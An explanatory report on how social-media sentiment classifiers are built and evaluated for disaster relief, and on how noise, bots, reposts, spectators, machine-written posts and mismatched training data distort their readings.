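# How reliable are social-media sentiment classifiers for guiding disaster relief?

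## How is a sentiment reading made from disaster posts?

Sentiment analysis uses software to sort texts by the feeling or opinion they express, most often into positive, negative and neutral. The field developed after 2000 around product and film reviews. In disaster work, the texts are social-media posts about a flood, a fire or a storm. A sentiment classifier is the program that labels each post. A sentiment reading is the figure an official sees, such as the share of negative posts in a district on one day. Sentiment readings are attractive because they are fast. A survey takes time to run and analyse, and people who are without electricity or busy cleaning up after a flood rarely answer one.

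Researchers began applying sentiment classifiers to disaster posts in the early 2010s. In *A Demographic Analysis of Online Sentiment during Hurricane Irene* (2012), Mandel, Culotta and colleagues trained a classifier to separate "concerned" messages from unconcerned ones as the storm moved up the US east coast in August 2011. The concerned share peaked on 26 August, a day before the eye came ashore. *Mapping Moods* (Caragea, Squicciarini and colleagues, 2014) mapped labelled posts from Hurricane Sandy, which struck in 2012. A longer version of that work, *Sentiment analysis during Hurricane Sandy in emergency response* (Neppalli, Caragea and colleagues, 2017), found that negative posts clustered closer to the storm than positive ones, and suggested that responders focus relief on strongly negative clusters near the landfall. *An Overview of Sentiment Analysis in Social Media* (Beigi, Hu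 and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the field and expected sentiment analysis to help authorities find the worst-hit areas and the kinds of help people needed. These hopes were ambitious, because researchers had trained the classifiers on only a few hundred labelled posts.

### From one post to a map

Take an invented post, written on the third day of a flood in an invented town called Hartwell:

> Day three and Mill Road is still under water. No pump from the council. Thank God for neighbours with soup. #flood

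An analyst, who may work for the agency, a university or a monitoring company, first collects posts by choosing a platform and a list of search words. The choice of platform affects the kind of posts collected. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (Li, 2026) describes X (formerly Twitter) as short, rapid and event-driven, Reddit as longer and more discursive, and Facebook as a place for local coordination. *DisImpact* (2026), a study of recent US hurricanes and wildfires, used posts from Reddit, TikTok and YouTube and left out X because access on the scale needed was too expensive.

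The choice of search words then narrows the collection further. For *Beyond What Is Visible*, a study of the January 2025 wildfires in Southern California, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Brandwatch, a commercial monitoring service, to search for "wildfire", "bushfire", "California fire", "CAfire" and "CALfire", and got 131,268 posts. With a similar list for Hartwell, the Mill Road post gets in only because its writer added a hashtag, since the list would not include "under water". For *Social Media Information Sharing for Natural Disaster Response*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2020) searched more narrowly, pairing the name of each disaster with a need such as housing, food or medical supplies. That suits a study of shortages, but it skews the collection towards people who mention them, before a classifier has measured any sentiment.

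A search for "flood" also returns posts about a flood of emails or tears, so most projects add a relevance filter to remove posts that aren't about the disaster. Li recommends searching with fairly broad keywords, then using a large language model (LLM) or a small purpose-built classifier to remove the false matches. Whoever sets up the filter must decide what counts as "about the disaster", including whether to keep posts about the flood from people who aren't in it, such as a prayer for Hartwell from another continent.

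Some cleaning is routine, but it also includes deciding whether to keep reposts. Li points out that a repost can serve as evidence of how common a view is or of how far a message has spread, and that mixing the two biases estimates of opinion. In the Sandy collection of Neppalli and colleagues, 6.1 million of the 12.9 million tweets were retweets, so dropping them would remove almost half of the material. The programmer also makes smaller decisions, such as how to split messages into words. Mandel and colleagues compared two ways of doing this and found that stripping out all punctuation gave an average accuracy of 80.6 per cent across their set-ups, against 77.8 per cent for keeping it.

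The next step is to locate the post. Under 1 per cent of tweets carry coordinates, according to research cited in *CrisiSense-RAG* (2026). In the Sandy collection, 74,708 of the 12.9 million did. Analysts have to infer a location for the rest. Ma and colleagues took coordinates where they existed, then had an LLM look for clues in the text, and used the user's profile where necessary. The invented post mentions "Mill Road", which could be in any number of towns, so its location has to come from the writer's profile, which lists "Hartwell". This could put the complaint in the wrong town, because the writer may have moved without updating the profile or may be describing a flood somewhere else.

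By this point, researchers have usually dropped most of the posts they collected. Ma and colleagues kept 28,267 of their 131,268 wildfire posts, a little over a fifth, spread across 29 cities, partly because their method also needed phone-movement data for the same city and day. Mandel and colleagues had 65,062 messages that matched their Irene keywords and could place 15,721 of them in the affected states.

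A classifier then labels each surviving post, and the designer of the dashboard chooses how to turn labels into a number. Suppose Hartwell has 100 posts on day three: 70 neutral, 20 negative and 10 positive. The simplest reading is the negative share, 20 per cent. Ma and colleagues used a different formula. They subtracted negative posts from positive ones and divided by the number of both together, adding up all days since the start:

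(positive − negative) / (positive + negative)

For Hartwell's single day, this gives a score of (10 − 20) / 30, or −0.33, on a scale from −1 to +1. The score excludes neutral posts, so if a stricter relevance filter removed 60 of the 70 neutral posts, it would stay at −0.33 while the negative share rose from 20 to 50 per cent. A town where every non-neutral post is negative scores −1 whether it has three such posts or three thousand. Because the counts are cumulative, a sudden change in mood late in the disaster moves the score only slowly. Finally, someone chooses the map's colours and the cut-offs between them, which make Hartwell orange.

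### Three ways to label the same post

A lexicon classifier uses a fixed list of scored words. In the simplest form, as Dong and colleagues describe it, the program adds the scores of the words in a post and labels the post positive if the total is above zero and negative otherwise. Suppose the list scores "thank" at +2 and "no" at −1 and has no entry for any other word in the Mill Road post. The total is +1, so the post is labeled positive. The water and the missing pump don't affect the total because the words for them are ordinary nouns with no scores. Adding "flood" to the list at −2 would bring the total to −1 and make the label negative, but it would also lower the score of every other post with that hashtag by two.

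VADER, probably the best-known lexicon classifier, combines a word list with rules and scores text from −1 to +1. The cut-offs between labels are set by convention. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, counted scores of 0.05 and above as positive, −0.05 and below as negative, and anything in between as neutral. Lexicon classifiers are fast, and anyone can check how they produced a label. According to Li, they handle slang, sarcasm and words whose use changes from one subject to another poorly.

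A fine-tuned encoder is a moderate-sized language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that developers train first on a large amount of raw text and then on posts with human labels. It does not use a word list. *AI in Mental Health* (2025), a study of chatbot answers, used a RoBERTa model first trained on about 124 million tweets from 2018 to 2021 and then fine-tuned on TweetEval, a public benchmark.

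The encoder converts the whole post into a list of numbers, in which each word's contribution depends on the words around it. "No" before "pump" therefore has a different effect from "no" before "worries". A final layer combines these numbers, using weights learned in training, into one raw score per label. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. If the Mill Road post had raw scores of 2.0 for negative, 1.0 for positive and 0.5 for neutral, the probabilities would be 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and the classifier would label the post negative. Counts of posts usually use only the label, so a post at 0.36 negative, barely ahead of the other labels, affects the reading as much as one at 0.99.

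The third family, prompted large language models (LLMs), needs no training on the task. Someone writes instructions in plain language, adds the post and asks the model for a label. The prompt is called "zero-shot" if it contains no examples and "few-shot" if it contains a few. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of comments on Bangladesh's July Uprising, used a few-shot prompt with seven examples, including sarcastic and politically indirect ones.

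Ma and colleagues printed their full prompt, which lists rules for the LLM to apply in order. A post is negative if it conveys complaint, fear, loss, harm, danger or any of several similar things, "even if mixed with facts". It is positive if it clearly expresses relief, gratitude, praise or hope. It is neutral if it is informational or ambiguous, and the last rule is "When unsure, choose neutral." An LLM that follows these rules should call the Mill Road post negative, because the complaint about the pump meets the first rule before the soup can count under the second. If the first two rules were swapped, the same post would be positive. The last rule puts doubtful posts in the neutral class, which the formula above leaves out.

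So the lexicon labels the post positive, while the other two, on these assumptions, label it negative. Researchers also combine the families in practice. Li notes that running an LLM over millions of posts is expensive. Ma and colleagues used a small LLM, an eight-billion-parameter Mistral model, to produce a large set of rough labels. They began training a lighter classifier on these labels and finished with human labels.

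### Sentiment, emotion, stance and need

The Mill Road post expresses both irritation and gratitude, but a single three-way label can record only one of them. Several related techniques extract different information from the same text, and reports on disaster software do not always distinguish between them.

Emotion detection replaces the labels "positive" and "negative" with more specific emotions. *Sentiment and Social Signals in the Climate Crisis* (Shaeri, Mohammadpour and colleagues, 2025) gives anger, anxiety, empathy, sadness, joy and frustration as examples. Fear the night before a flood and grief the week after are both negative, but a relief agency would respond to them quite differently.

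Stance detection measures a writer's position on a named target. In Li's example, a post full of fear about COVID-19 supports the lockdown, so its tone is negative but its stance is favourable. McCreadie (2016) argued in *Comparing Overall and Targeted Sentiments in Social Media during Crises* that the overall sentiment of a crisis post can miss feelings aimed at particular people or organisations. The Mill Road post, for example, is against the council and for the neighbours.

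For relief work, the most important distinction is between sentiment classifiers and classifiers that sort posts by humanitarian content. The standard dataset for the second kind is HumAID, for which human annotators sorted 77,484 tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019 into ten categories. These include requests or urgent needs, infrastructure and utility damage, injured or dead people, displaced people and evacuations, and sympathy and support. The categories don't correspond to sentiment. "Insulin needed at 14 Mill Road, ground floor" is an urgent request in a neutral tone, while "Heartbroken watching the news from Hartwell" is negative but asks for nothing. A sentiment classifier that labelled both correctly would include the heartbroken post in its negative count but not the request for insulin.

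Agencies that switch to the humanitarian categories may still have trouble identifying urgent requests. *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (Molek, Venable and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small LLMs on HumAID, all able to run on a laptop and none trained on the task. The best model overall had an F1 score of 0.894 for posts about injured or dead people, but only 0.394 for urgent requests (the next part explains the measure; 1 is perfect). Another model found 82 per cent of the real requests, but only 9 per cent of the posts it flagged were requests, so a reader would go through about ten false alarms for each real one. Real requests also often lack useful details. The researchers had a larger LLM check 1,651 of them for six such details, including location, what people needed and how many needed it. It found none of the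 six in 410 requests and four, the most in any request, in just 18.

### How researchers score a classifier

Researchers test a classifier by comparing its labels with gold labels, the ones that human annotators settled on. Ma and colleagues had two trained annotators label 2,000 tweets for each disaster. Neppalli and colleagues asked three volunteers to label 700 tweets about Sandy, discarded the ones they disagreed on and tested on the remaining 602. Their scores therefore measure performance on posts clear enough for three people to agree on, but a live map also includes less clear posts.

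The 100 Hartwell posts illustrate how the usual measures work. In the table below, the rows are the gold labels and the columns are an invented classifier's labels.

| Gold label | Labelled negative | Labelled neutral | Labelled positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 14 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Neutral | 8 | 60 | 2 | 70 |
| Positive | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 23 | 69 | 8 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of posts with the right label: 14 + 60 + 5, or 79 per cent.

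Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of truly negative posts that the classifier labels negative. Here it is 14 of 20, or 70 per cent. Specificity is the share of all other posts that the classifier does not label negative. The classifier wrongly labels 9 of the 80 neutral or positive posts as negative, so specificity is 71 of 80, or 89 per cent.

F1 combines the misses and false alarms for one class into a single number. It is twice the number of posts correctly put in the class, divided by the number the classifier put there plus the number that belong there. For the negative class, that is 28 / (23 + 20), or 0.65. The neutral class gets 0.86 and the positive class 0.56. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the three, 0.69, so the 10 positive posts count as much as the 70 neutral ones.

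Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Random labels in the same proportions as this classifier's would still match the gold labels at an expected rate of about 0.54 (0.20 × 0.23 for negative, plus 0.70 × 0.69 for neutral, plus 0.10 × 0.08 for positive). Kappa divides the classifier's agreement above that level by the maximum possible above it: (0.79 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or roughly 0.55.

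A rule that calls every post neutral would have an accuracy of 70 per cent, only nine points below the classifier's. Its specificity would be 100 per cent because it never raises a false alarm, but its sensitivity and kappa would both be zero. Its F1 would be 0.82 for the neutral class and zero for the other two, giving a macro-F1 of 0.27. Its reading for Hartwell would be 0 per cent negative every day, however high the water rose.

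A similar case appears in published results on California wildfire posts. Ma and colleagues compared several models, including a text-only model trained on all cities together, which had an accuracy of 71.4 per cent, and the small Mistral LLM, which had 67.9 per cent. But the text-only model's macro-F1 was 0.2778, against 0.5107 for the LLM, and 0.2778 is exactly what a rule giving every post the most common label would score at that accuracy. *Bridging the Urban Divide* (Ma, Kamili and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same data, also reports the model's average recall as 0.3333. A constant rule would score the same, because it gets everything right in one class and nothing right in the other two. The model had most likely learned to label every post "neutral".

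In a milder case, Mandel and colleagues' Irene study tested its classifier on 200 new messages, and it was right on 86 per cent of them. But 165 of the messages were unconcerned, so a program that always answered "unconcerned" would have been right on 82.5 per cent. An accuracy figure means little unless readers also know what share of the messages belonged to the largest class.

Kappa can also measure how well human annotators agree with each other. Mandel and colleagues had a second person relabel 100 messages, half of them concerned and half not, and the two people agreed on 93 per cent. With an even split, they would agree on 50 per cent by chance, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.86. If the sample had been as unbalanced as their 200 fresh messages, the same 93 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.76. For the wildfire posts, Ma and colleagues used a related measure,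 Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their two trained annotators, working from written definitions of all three labels, reached 0.763.

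## How much does noise in the collected posts distort the reading?

Even a classifier that labels every post correctly gives a wrong reading if many of the posts have nothing to do with the disaster. Suppose a search for "flood" returns 60 posts about the flood in Hartwell and 40 about other things. If 30 of the flood posts and 4 of the others are negative, the dashboard will show 34 per cent negative, even though 50 per cent of the posts about the flood are negative.

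More generally, call the relevant share of the collection r, the negative share of the relevant posts p, and the negative share of the irrelevant posts q. Then:

reading = r × p + (1 − r) × q

The error (the reading minus p) is (1 − r) × (q − p), which in the example is 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.5), or −0.16. Noise pulls the reading towards q, the negative share among the stray posts. If the 40 stray posts had been complaints about scam calls, 80 per cent of them negative, the reading would have been 62 per cent, too high instead of too low.

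A constant error would do little harm to an official who only watches the trend, but r, the share of collected posts that are relevant, changes as public attention moves on. Suppose r is 80 per cent in the first days and 40 per cent two weeks later, while p and q stay at 50 and 10 per cent. The reading falls from 42 to 26 per cent, which looks like recovery even though the people writing about the flood feel no better.

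An analyst can correct the error by reading a random sample of the posts to estimate r and q, then solving for p, which gives (0.34 − 0.4 × 0.1) / 0.6 = 0.50. Each place and period needs a new sample because r and q change.

### Off-topic matches

The most common irrelevant posts use disaster words figuratively. Gopal, Prabha and colleagues (2026), in *Social media for managing disasters triggered by natural hazards*, give "landslide victory", "flood of emotions" and "market flooded" as examples. Most such posts are neutral or cheerful, so they probably lower the share of posts classified as negative. For example, election-night posts about a "landslide victory" could make a landslide-prone district seem to be calming down.

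The review covers 250 studies published between January 2010 and September 2023, so it shows little about how teams now filter posts with LLMs. About 70 per cent of the studies collected posts by keyword. Few added exclusion rules, which drop posts containing words such as "election" or "songs". The share was about 12 per cent according to the review's text and 14 per cent according to a chart covering 176 of the studies. Only about 2 per cent checked whether their rules removed the right posts.

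Gopal and colleagues tested their own exclusion rules on 1,000 tweets sent from India in 2019 and 2020 that had matched disaster keywords. The rules used about 56 terms related to elections, music, markets and emotions. They removed around 80 per cent of the irrelevant tweets but also around 20 per cent of the relevant ones, with the music terms causing much of that loss. The reviewers consider this good enough for a first pass, provided someone keeps the list up to date.

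Whether the filter is good enough for a sentiment reading depends on which relevant posts it removes. At those rates, the 100 posts in the example shrink to 48 relevant and 8 irrelevant ones. If the 12 lost flood posts are a random selection, the reading rises from 34 to 44 per cent, a clear improvement. If all 12 are negative, it stays at 34 per cent. If none is negative, it overshoots to 55 per cent. The emotion terms are the most worrying, since a rule written to remove "flood of emotions" may also remove posts in which people describe their emotions about a flood.

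### Word lists and trained filters

The alternative to a word list is a filter trained on labelled examples. To, Agrawal and colleagues compared the two in *On Identifying Disaster-Related Tweets* (2017), using eleven US disasters from 2014 and 2015. They built an unusually thorough word list by starting with a few core words, searching the tweets for hashtags containing them, and having crowd workers remove false matches, such as "#fireworks" for a wildfire. The filter was a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) trained on several thousand labelled tweets for each type of disaster.

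The two filters' selections overlapped little. In the counties hit by the 2014 Napa earthquake, the word list selected 8,548 tweets and the trained filter 116,187, with 3,948 in common. The trained filter accepted about 40 per cent of all tweets from the area over 16 days, and it is unlikely that so many were about the earthquake.

To and colleagues then measured how this affected sentiment in two of the disasters. With the word list, negative tweets far outnumbered positive ones in the first hour after the Napa earthquake and on the worst days of a New York storm. The pattern was much less clear with the trained filter, and they blamed irrelevant tweets with a more positive tone, which is the mixing problem again, with a low r and a q well below p.

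The result is plausible, but the evidence for the word list is weaker than the paper suggests. Nobody had labelled these tweets by hand, so the researchers treated the tweets that both filters selected as the correct ones and divided their number by each filter's total. On this measure, the filter that selects fewer tweets always scores higher. The word list also scored higher in a test on human-labelled tweets, but the researchers had drawn its hashtags from the whole dataset, including the half used for testing. The main argument for the word list's sentiment curve is that it looks as one would expect. A list built around "quake" may itself favour alarmed posts. For example, it missed a relevant tweet from someone who reported a lot of shaking but no damage.

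Word lists performed worse in a larger comparison from 2020, *Analysis of Detection Models for Disaster-Related Tweets*, by Wiegmann, Kersten and colleagues. They tested a standard list of disaster terms on human-labelled tweets from 46 disasters. Almost 99 per cent of the tweets that the list selected were relevant, but it found only 45 per cent of the relevant ones. The best filter trained on all disaster types found 83 per cent, and 95 per cent of its selections were relevant. The list's true performance is probably worse, because the original collectors had found most of the relevant tweets by keyword. To and colleagues' hand-checked hashtags, which were specific to each event, may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

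Those high precision figures come from test sets in which half of the tweets were relevant, a far larger share than in real streams. On tweets from quiet periods, the best filters for single disaster types wrongly accepted 3.8 per cent, and Wiegmann and colleagues warn that this may be too many where unrelated tweets outnumber related ones by 10,000 to 1. The errors are a problem even when relevant tweets are much more common. In the affected counties that To and colleagues studied, the word list marked between 2 and 7 per cent of tweets as relevant. If 30 of every 1,000 tweets are relevant, a filter that finds 84 per cent of them (the average for those single-type filters) and wrongly accepts 3.8 per cent of the rest keeps 25 relevant tweets and 37 irrelevant ones. About 60 per cent of the tweets reaching the sentiment classifier are then off topic.

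### Reposts and headlines

Published figures for "cleaned" collections can mislead readers about how much off-topic material researchers removed. In *TweetDIS*, Tekumalla and Banda (2022) combined four public hurricane collections containing 51.5 million tweets and cut them by about four-fifths, to 9.8 million "clean" ones. They define a clean tweet as one that is not a retweet, so this step removed reposts, however relevant, and left off-topic originals in.

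Reposts skew the reading towards whatever spreads. The earlier Hartwell collection has 100 posts, 20 of them negative. If 50 people repost a complaint about the council, the negative share rises to 47 per cent, but if they repost a thank-you to the volunteers, it falls to 13 per cent. To and colleagues kept retweets because they wanted to study forwarding, while Tekumalla and Banda dropped them, so sentiment readings from the two collections can't be compared directly.

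Removing identical texts can also discard separate reports, and short, blunt posts are the most likely to be lost. If two neighbours independently write "power out again", they are counted as one person, while someone who describes the same power cut at length is always counted.

Posts from news and official accounts are a different kind of noise, since they are on topic and often accurate. A sample tweet in *TweetDIS* begins "death toll rises further, hundreds left homeless". Under the prompt that Ma and colleagues used for the California fires, this tweet is negative because it reports loss and harm. A town with three busy newsrooms would therefore look more distressed than a town with none. Official accounts probably have the opposite effect, because they post neutral notices about shelters and warm thanks to the emergency services.

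Such accounts can be prominent in the data. *Building Bridges between Users and Content across Multiple Platforms during Natural Disasters* (Ng, Farr and Cruickshank, 2025) studied Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the United States in 2024, by linking users who posted similar texts. The most common affiliations in the resulting network were news broadcasters, aid organisations, regional news agencies and conspiracy theorists. An agency that wants to know how residents feel should count these accounts separately.

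### Spam, bots and campaigns

A few very active accounts can create an apparent change in mood. To and colleagues treated anyone who posted more than 15 tweets a day as a spammer. These were 1,937 of 144,297 users, a little over 1 per cent (the paper says 0.8), and they had written 23 per cent of all the tweets. In the New York storm data, a peak in sentiment-bearing tweets on day ten disappeared when the spam was removed. Fifty accounts had each posted between 331 and 1,121 tweets that day, mostly repeating the same text. The 15-tweet limit also excludes a resident who posts more than 15 updates in a day from a flooded street.

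Automated accounts are harder to find when they post less often, and estimates of their share of posts vary. *A global comparison of social media bot and human characteristics* (Ng and Carley, 2025) attributes about 20 per cent of the chatter about global events to bots. The preprint, *What is a Social Media Bot?* (2025), says this figure is based on roughly 200 million users across seven events. A 2023 study, *Social Bots’ Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter*, put the share at 26.4 per cent of 54,919 tweets.

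The figures for Helene and Milton are far lower overall. Ng and colleagues classed 67.2 per cent of "bridging" users, those who connect otherwise separate groups, as bots, but only 0.5 per cent of the rest. Since bridging users made up less than 1 per cent of the network, bots would be only about 1 per cent of all users. The study was small, with 5,000 posts from X for each hurricane and far fewer from YouTube and Reddit. Its software also classified accounts by username alone, so neither the 67 per cent nor the 1 per cent should be assumed to hold for another disaster.

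The direction of the effect is a little clearer than its size. Ng and Carley found that bots use more positive terms than humans, which would make the public look calmer than it is. Bots also use more hashtags, so a hashtag search probably collects a disproportionate number of them. A bot needn't be hostile to distort the reading. An account that automatically posts river levels is useful to a flood team, but it adds a neutral post every hour that reflects no one's mood.

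Coordinated campaigns can get past both kinds of check, because the organisers can spread the work over many accounts, each posting on topic a few times a day. Relevance filters don't remove conspiracy posts either, because those posts are about the disaster. After an earthquake killed more than 260 people in Indonesia in November 2022, researchers collected tweets about earthquakes and found that conspiracy theories dominated the discussion, according to *Rise of malicious bots*, published by IIASA, an international research institute in Austria. Some of the tweets blamed a US research programme or the particle physics laboratory CERN. A classifier may well count the anger or fear in such posts as distress.

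### Machine-written posts

LLMs have made it easy to produce posts that don't repeat each other, so removing duplicates doesn't filter them out. In September 2026, Lead Stories, the fact-checking site that published *Prebunk* (2026), found that AI tools had produced many of the viral posts reporting tremors in various US states. Two days later, it described a similar wave of made-up severe-weather warnings. *AI’s latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement* (Vargas, 2026) reported fabricated and recycled disaster videos from Venezuela and China. Fakes like these probably raise the share of negative posts twice, through the alarming post itself and through sincere replies from people who believe it.

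Ordinary use of writing assistants may distort the reading in the opposite direction. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for machine-written text in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. They found little overall, though the share reached up to 9 per cent in some communities and months. The machine-written text was warmer in tone than human writing. A resident who asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint may therefore post a more polite one.

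How much AI-generated text disaster posts contain is unknown, mainly because the posts are so short. La Cava and colleagues examined only texts of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 9 million of their 38 million comments. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026), a study of almost a million LinkedIn posts, left out posts under 50 words because the detector needs more text, and the Mill Road post has only about 25 words. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, but web pages are a poor guide to what people post during a flood.

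The best evidence on short disaster posts suggests that filtering out the machine-written ones does not currently work. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, used an LLM to make three more versions of each of 3,000 real posts from nine disasters. The first version corrected only spelling and grammar, the second was a new post written from a list of the facts in the original, and the third was an emotional rewrite of the second. They then tested whether several detectors could separate the two human versions (the original and the corrected post) from the two machine-written ones.

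AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written post a higher score than a random human one, and guessing gives 0.5. Across 14 set-ups without disaster training, the detectors' AUROC ranged from 0.402 to 0.517. The methods included Fast-DetectGPT, which La Cava and colleagues had relied on for long Reddit comments. A detector made specifically for social media did no better at its normal setting, flagging 39.0 per cent of the machine-written posts and 37.8 per cent of the human ones. Using it as a filter would discard more than a third of the human posts and leave the proportion of machine-written posts almost unchanged.

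Training on disaster posts raised that detector's score to 0.817, but a crude classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length, hashtags and retweet markers, scored 0.784 at telling original posts from the factual machine-written ones. When Zhou and Zhan removed most of those markers, a retrained detector's score on the same comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594. The detector had apparently learned how the researchers' fakes were formatted, and anyone making new fakes could change the formatting. The fakes also came from a small seven-billion-parameter model, well behind the best current ones.

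A bigger problem for measuring sentiment is that the emotional rewrite changed the detectors' scores, although a machine had written both versions. With a strict threshold, three detectors built on Google's Gemma model flagged about 3 per cent of the factual posts but only 1.1 to 1.6 per cent of the emotional ones. These rates are low, but a filter that removes factual fakes more often than emotional ones itself changes the sentiment reading.

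Zhou and Zhan also point out that machine-written posts can be true and human-written ones false. A genuine victim may use an LLM to translate a message, so even a perfect detector would remove some real victims' posts. They recommend corroborating claims and checking sources instead of relying on a text detector. They also describe a hypothetical case in which a batch of invented rescue requests creates a false cluster of need and draws boats away from real ones. An attacker could easily shift the sentiment reading too. Adding 30 invented cries for help to the 100 Hartwell posts would raise the negative share from 20 to 38 per cent.

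### Spectators counted as residents

Tweets from outsiders can also outnumber those from the people affected. To and colleagues sorted tweets by county, counting a county as affected if it needed federal disaster assistance. In eight of the eleven disasters, the word list found more relevant tweets in unaffected counties nearby than in the affected ones. For mudslides in Washington state, it found 1,707 in unaffected counties and 174 in affected ones. Residents of affected counties were generally more likely to tweet about the disaster, but those counties produced far fewer tweets in total.

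A reading for the whole of Washington would thus have been 91 per cent spectators. If half of the residents' posts were negative and a fifth of the spectators' were, it would show about 23 per cent. The spectators could also push the figure up, with expressions of grief for example, but Neppalli and colleagues' finding that negative posts clustered closer to Hurricane Sandy suggests that distance usually dilutes distress. These researchers could separate the two groups because they used only tweets with coordinates, which few posts have. (Even a perfect separation leaves out residents who do not post at all.)

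There is a parallel in finance, where traders buy sentiment readings for individual companies. Akimitsu and Hounyo (2026), in *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?*, compared English-language Twitter sentiment about domestic and foreign companies listed in the United States. They argue that investors in a foreign company's home country, who know it best, are underrepresented in that feed. For domestic stocks, more erratic sentiment went with larger losses in the following quarter 78 per cent of the time, but for foreign stocks only 48 per cent. In their model, the difference comes from more repeat posters and more passing fads in the foreign feed. They inferred those proportions from totals, not individual accounts, and findings about share prices may not apply to disasters. Still, an agency that reads English posts about a disaster in a country where most people write in another language has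 much the same problem.

### What strict cleaning throws away

Stricter rules reduce most of this noise, but they also make the remaining posts less representative of what people wrote. After removing duplicates, Tekumalla and Banda had 7.1 million tweets that matched their 155 disaster phrases. They worried that phrases such as "death toll" also occur in posts about epidemics and shootings, so they kept only tweets with one of four words, such as "hurricane" or "earthquake". That left 846,927, or 12 per cent. The loss hardly matters for their purpose of building a large training set, but on a live map the same rule would remove a plea from someone who writes that the water has reached the stairs without naming the disaster. *DisImpact* shows a milder reduction in recent data, from 134,053 keyword matches to 69,794 posts.

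Length limits have a similar effect. Wiegmann and colleagues dropped tweets of fewer than five characters, which is a sensible way to remove fragments but would also remove a tweet that said only "help".

Some cleaning steps remove signs of emotion from a post. Tekumalla and Banda deleted emojis and emoticons. Wiegmann and colleagues replaced every emoji with the same tag, so a sobbing face and a thumbs-up became identical, and they shortened stretched words, which turns "sooo scared" into something closer to "so scared". This does little harm to a relevance filter, because emojis and stretched words reveal little about a post's topic. But they may be the only evidence a sentiment classifier has, as in a post that reads "Mill Road again" followed by three sobbing faces. Slang and misspellings also carry information, and Zhou and Zhan deliberately left them in their human posts because real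 crisis messages contain them.

The analyst can fix this with little extra work by keeping the original text, running the relevance filter on a cleaned copy and giving the original to the sentiment classifier. Translating symbols into words is risky. Software by To and colleagues turned a winking face into the word "happy", so a sarcastic post such as "Great job with the pumps ;)" would have gone to the classifier as praise for the council.

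## What do the training data teach a classifier to call negative?

Most sentiment classifiers learn what "negative" means from labelled examples that often have nothing to do with disasters. In *A Twitter Tale of Three Hurricanes*, Alam, Imran and colleagues (2018) ran about nine million tweets from Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria through a classifier trained on film reviews. Negative was the most common label on every day of all three hurricanes. The researchers suggested that authorities could monitor such results in real time and use them to guide their response.

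The classifier came from Stanford University. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) describes its training data, which consisted of 11,855 sentences from reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes, split into 215,154 phrases. Three people rated each phrase from very negative to very positive. The model calculates a sentiment for each word, then each phrase, then the whole sentence, so it can learn that "very good" is positive but "not very good" is negative.

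Critics and flood victims use the same words differently. A "powerful", "gripping" or "devastating" film is usually a good one, so a model trained on reviews may take "Powerful gusts on Mill Road, devastating" for praise. Critics use "slow" and "predictable" as complaints, but "River slow and predictable today" is good news in Hartwell. "Water at the second stair, Mum can't manage the ladder" contains nothing that critics use to praise or condemn a film, so the model has little basis for classifying it. The real model might classify some of these invented posts correctly, but only testing it on similar posts would show whether it does.

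The cleaning probably made things worse. Alam and colleagues removed punctuation, hashtags and "stop words", the very common words that programmers often discard. They don't say which list they used, but such lists usually include "not", "no" and "but". With such a list, "Not safe on Mill Road" would reach the classifier as "safe Mill Road". Socher and colleagues had presented the handling of negation as a particular strength of their model, but the model can't handle negations that have been removed from the text.

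In their hurricane paper, Alam and colleagues quote an accuracy of 80.7 per cent for the sentiment classifier. That figure is for every phrase in a set of film reviews, including single words and short fragments, most of which are neutral. Socher and colleagues themselves noted that classifiers with a neutral class were often right on fewer than 60 per cent of short Twitter messages. Alam and colleagues report no test of the sentiment labels on the hurricane tweets, although they did test their separate humanitarian classifier on 9,706 labelled disaster tweets, where it was right on 66 per cent. The daily chart may be correct, since people in a hurricane have many reasons to be negative, but a classifier that leaned negative on unfamiliar text would have produced much the same chart.

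### Large collections with the wrong labels

Researchers in 2018 had few alternatives, and although public disaster collections have grown since then, they have helped less than their size suggests. For *HumAID*, Alam, Qazi and colleagues (2021) filtered 24.9 million tweets down to 109,612 for crowd workers to label. They chose the categories to match what humanitarian organisations need to know. The earlier collections they reviewed have labels for relevance, type of information, severity of damage or whether the writer was an eyewitness, and they describe none with sentiment labels.

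Merging collections doesn't fill the gap. CrisisBench combines eight of them. *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts* (2026) explains that CrisisBench's makers had to map similar labels onto shared ones and drop records that didn't fit. Some of the original annotators' distinctions were lost. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (2025), a survey that counts nine sources instead of eight, lists CrisisBench under relevance and humanitarian classification. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Domain Crisis Classification for Low-Resource Scenarios* (2022) merged seven collections into 164,625 messages, but the only label all seven shared was whether a message was related to a crisis.

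The text of tweets can also be hard to get. *CrisisKD* (Haralović, Akca and colleagues, 2026) found that many collections of COVID-19 tweets contain only the tweets' ID numbers. Anyone who wants to read those tweets has to get them from X, which *DisImpact* left out as a source because of the cost.

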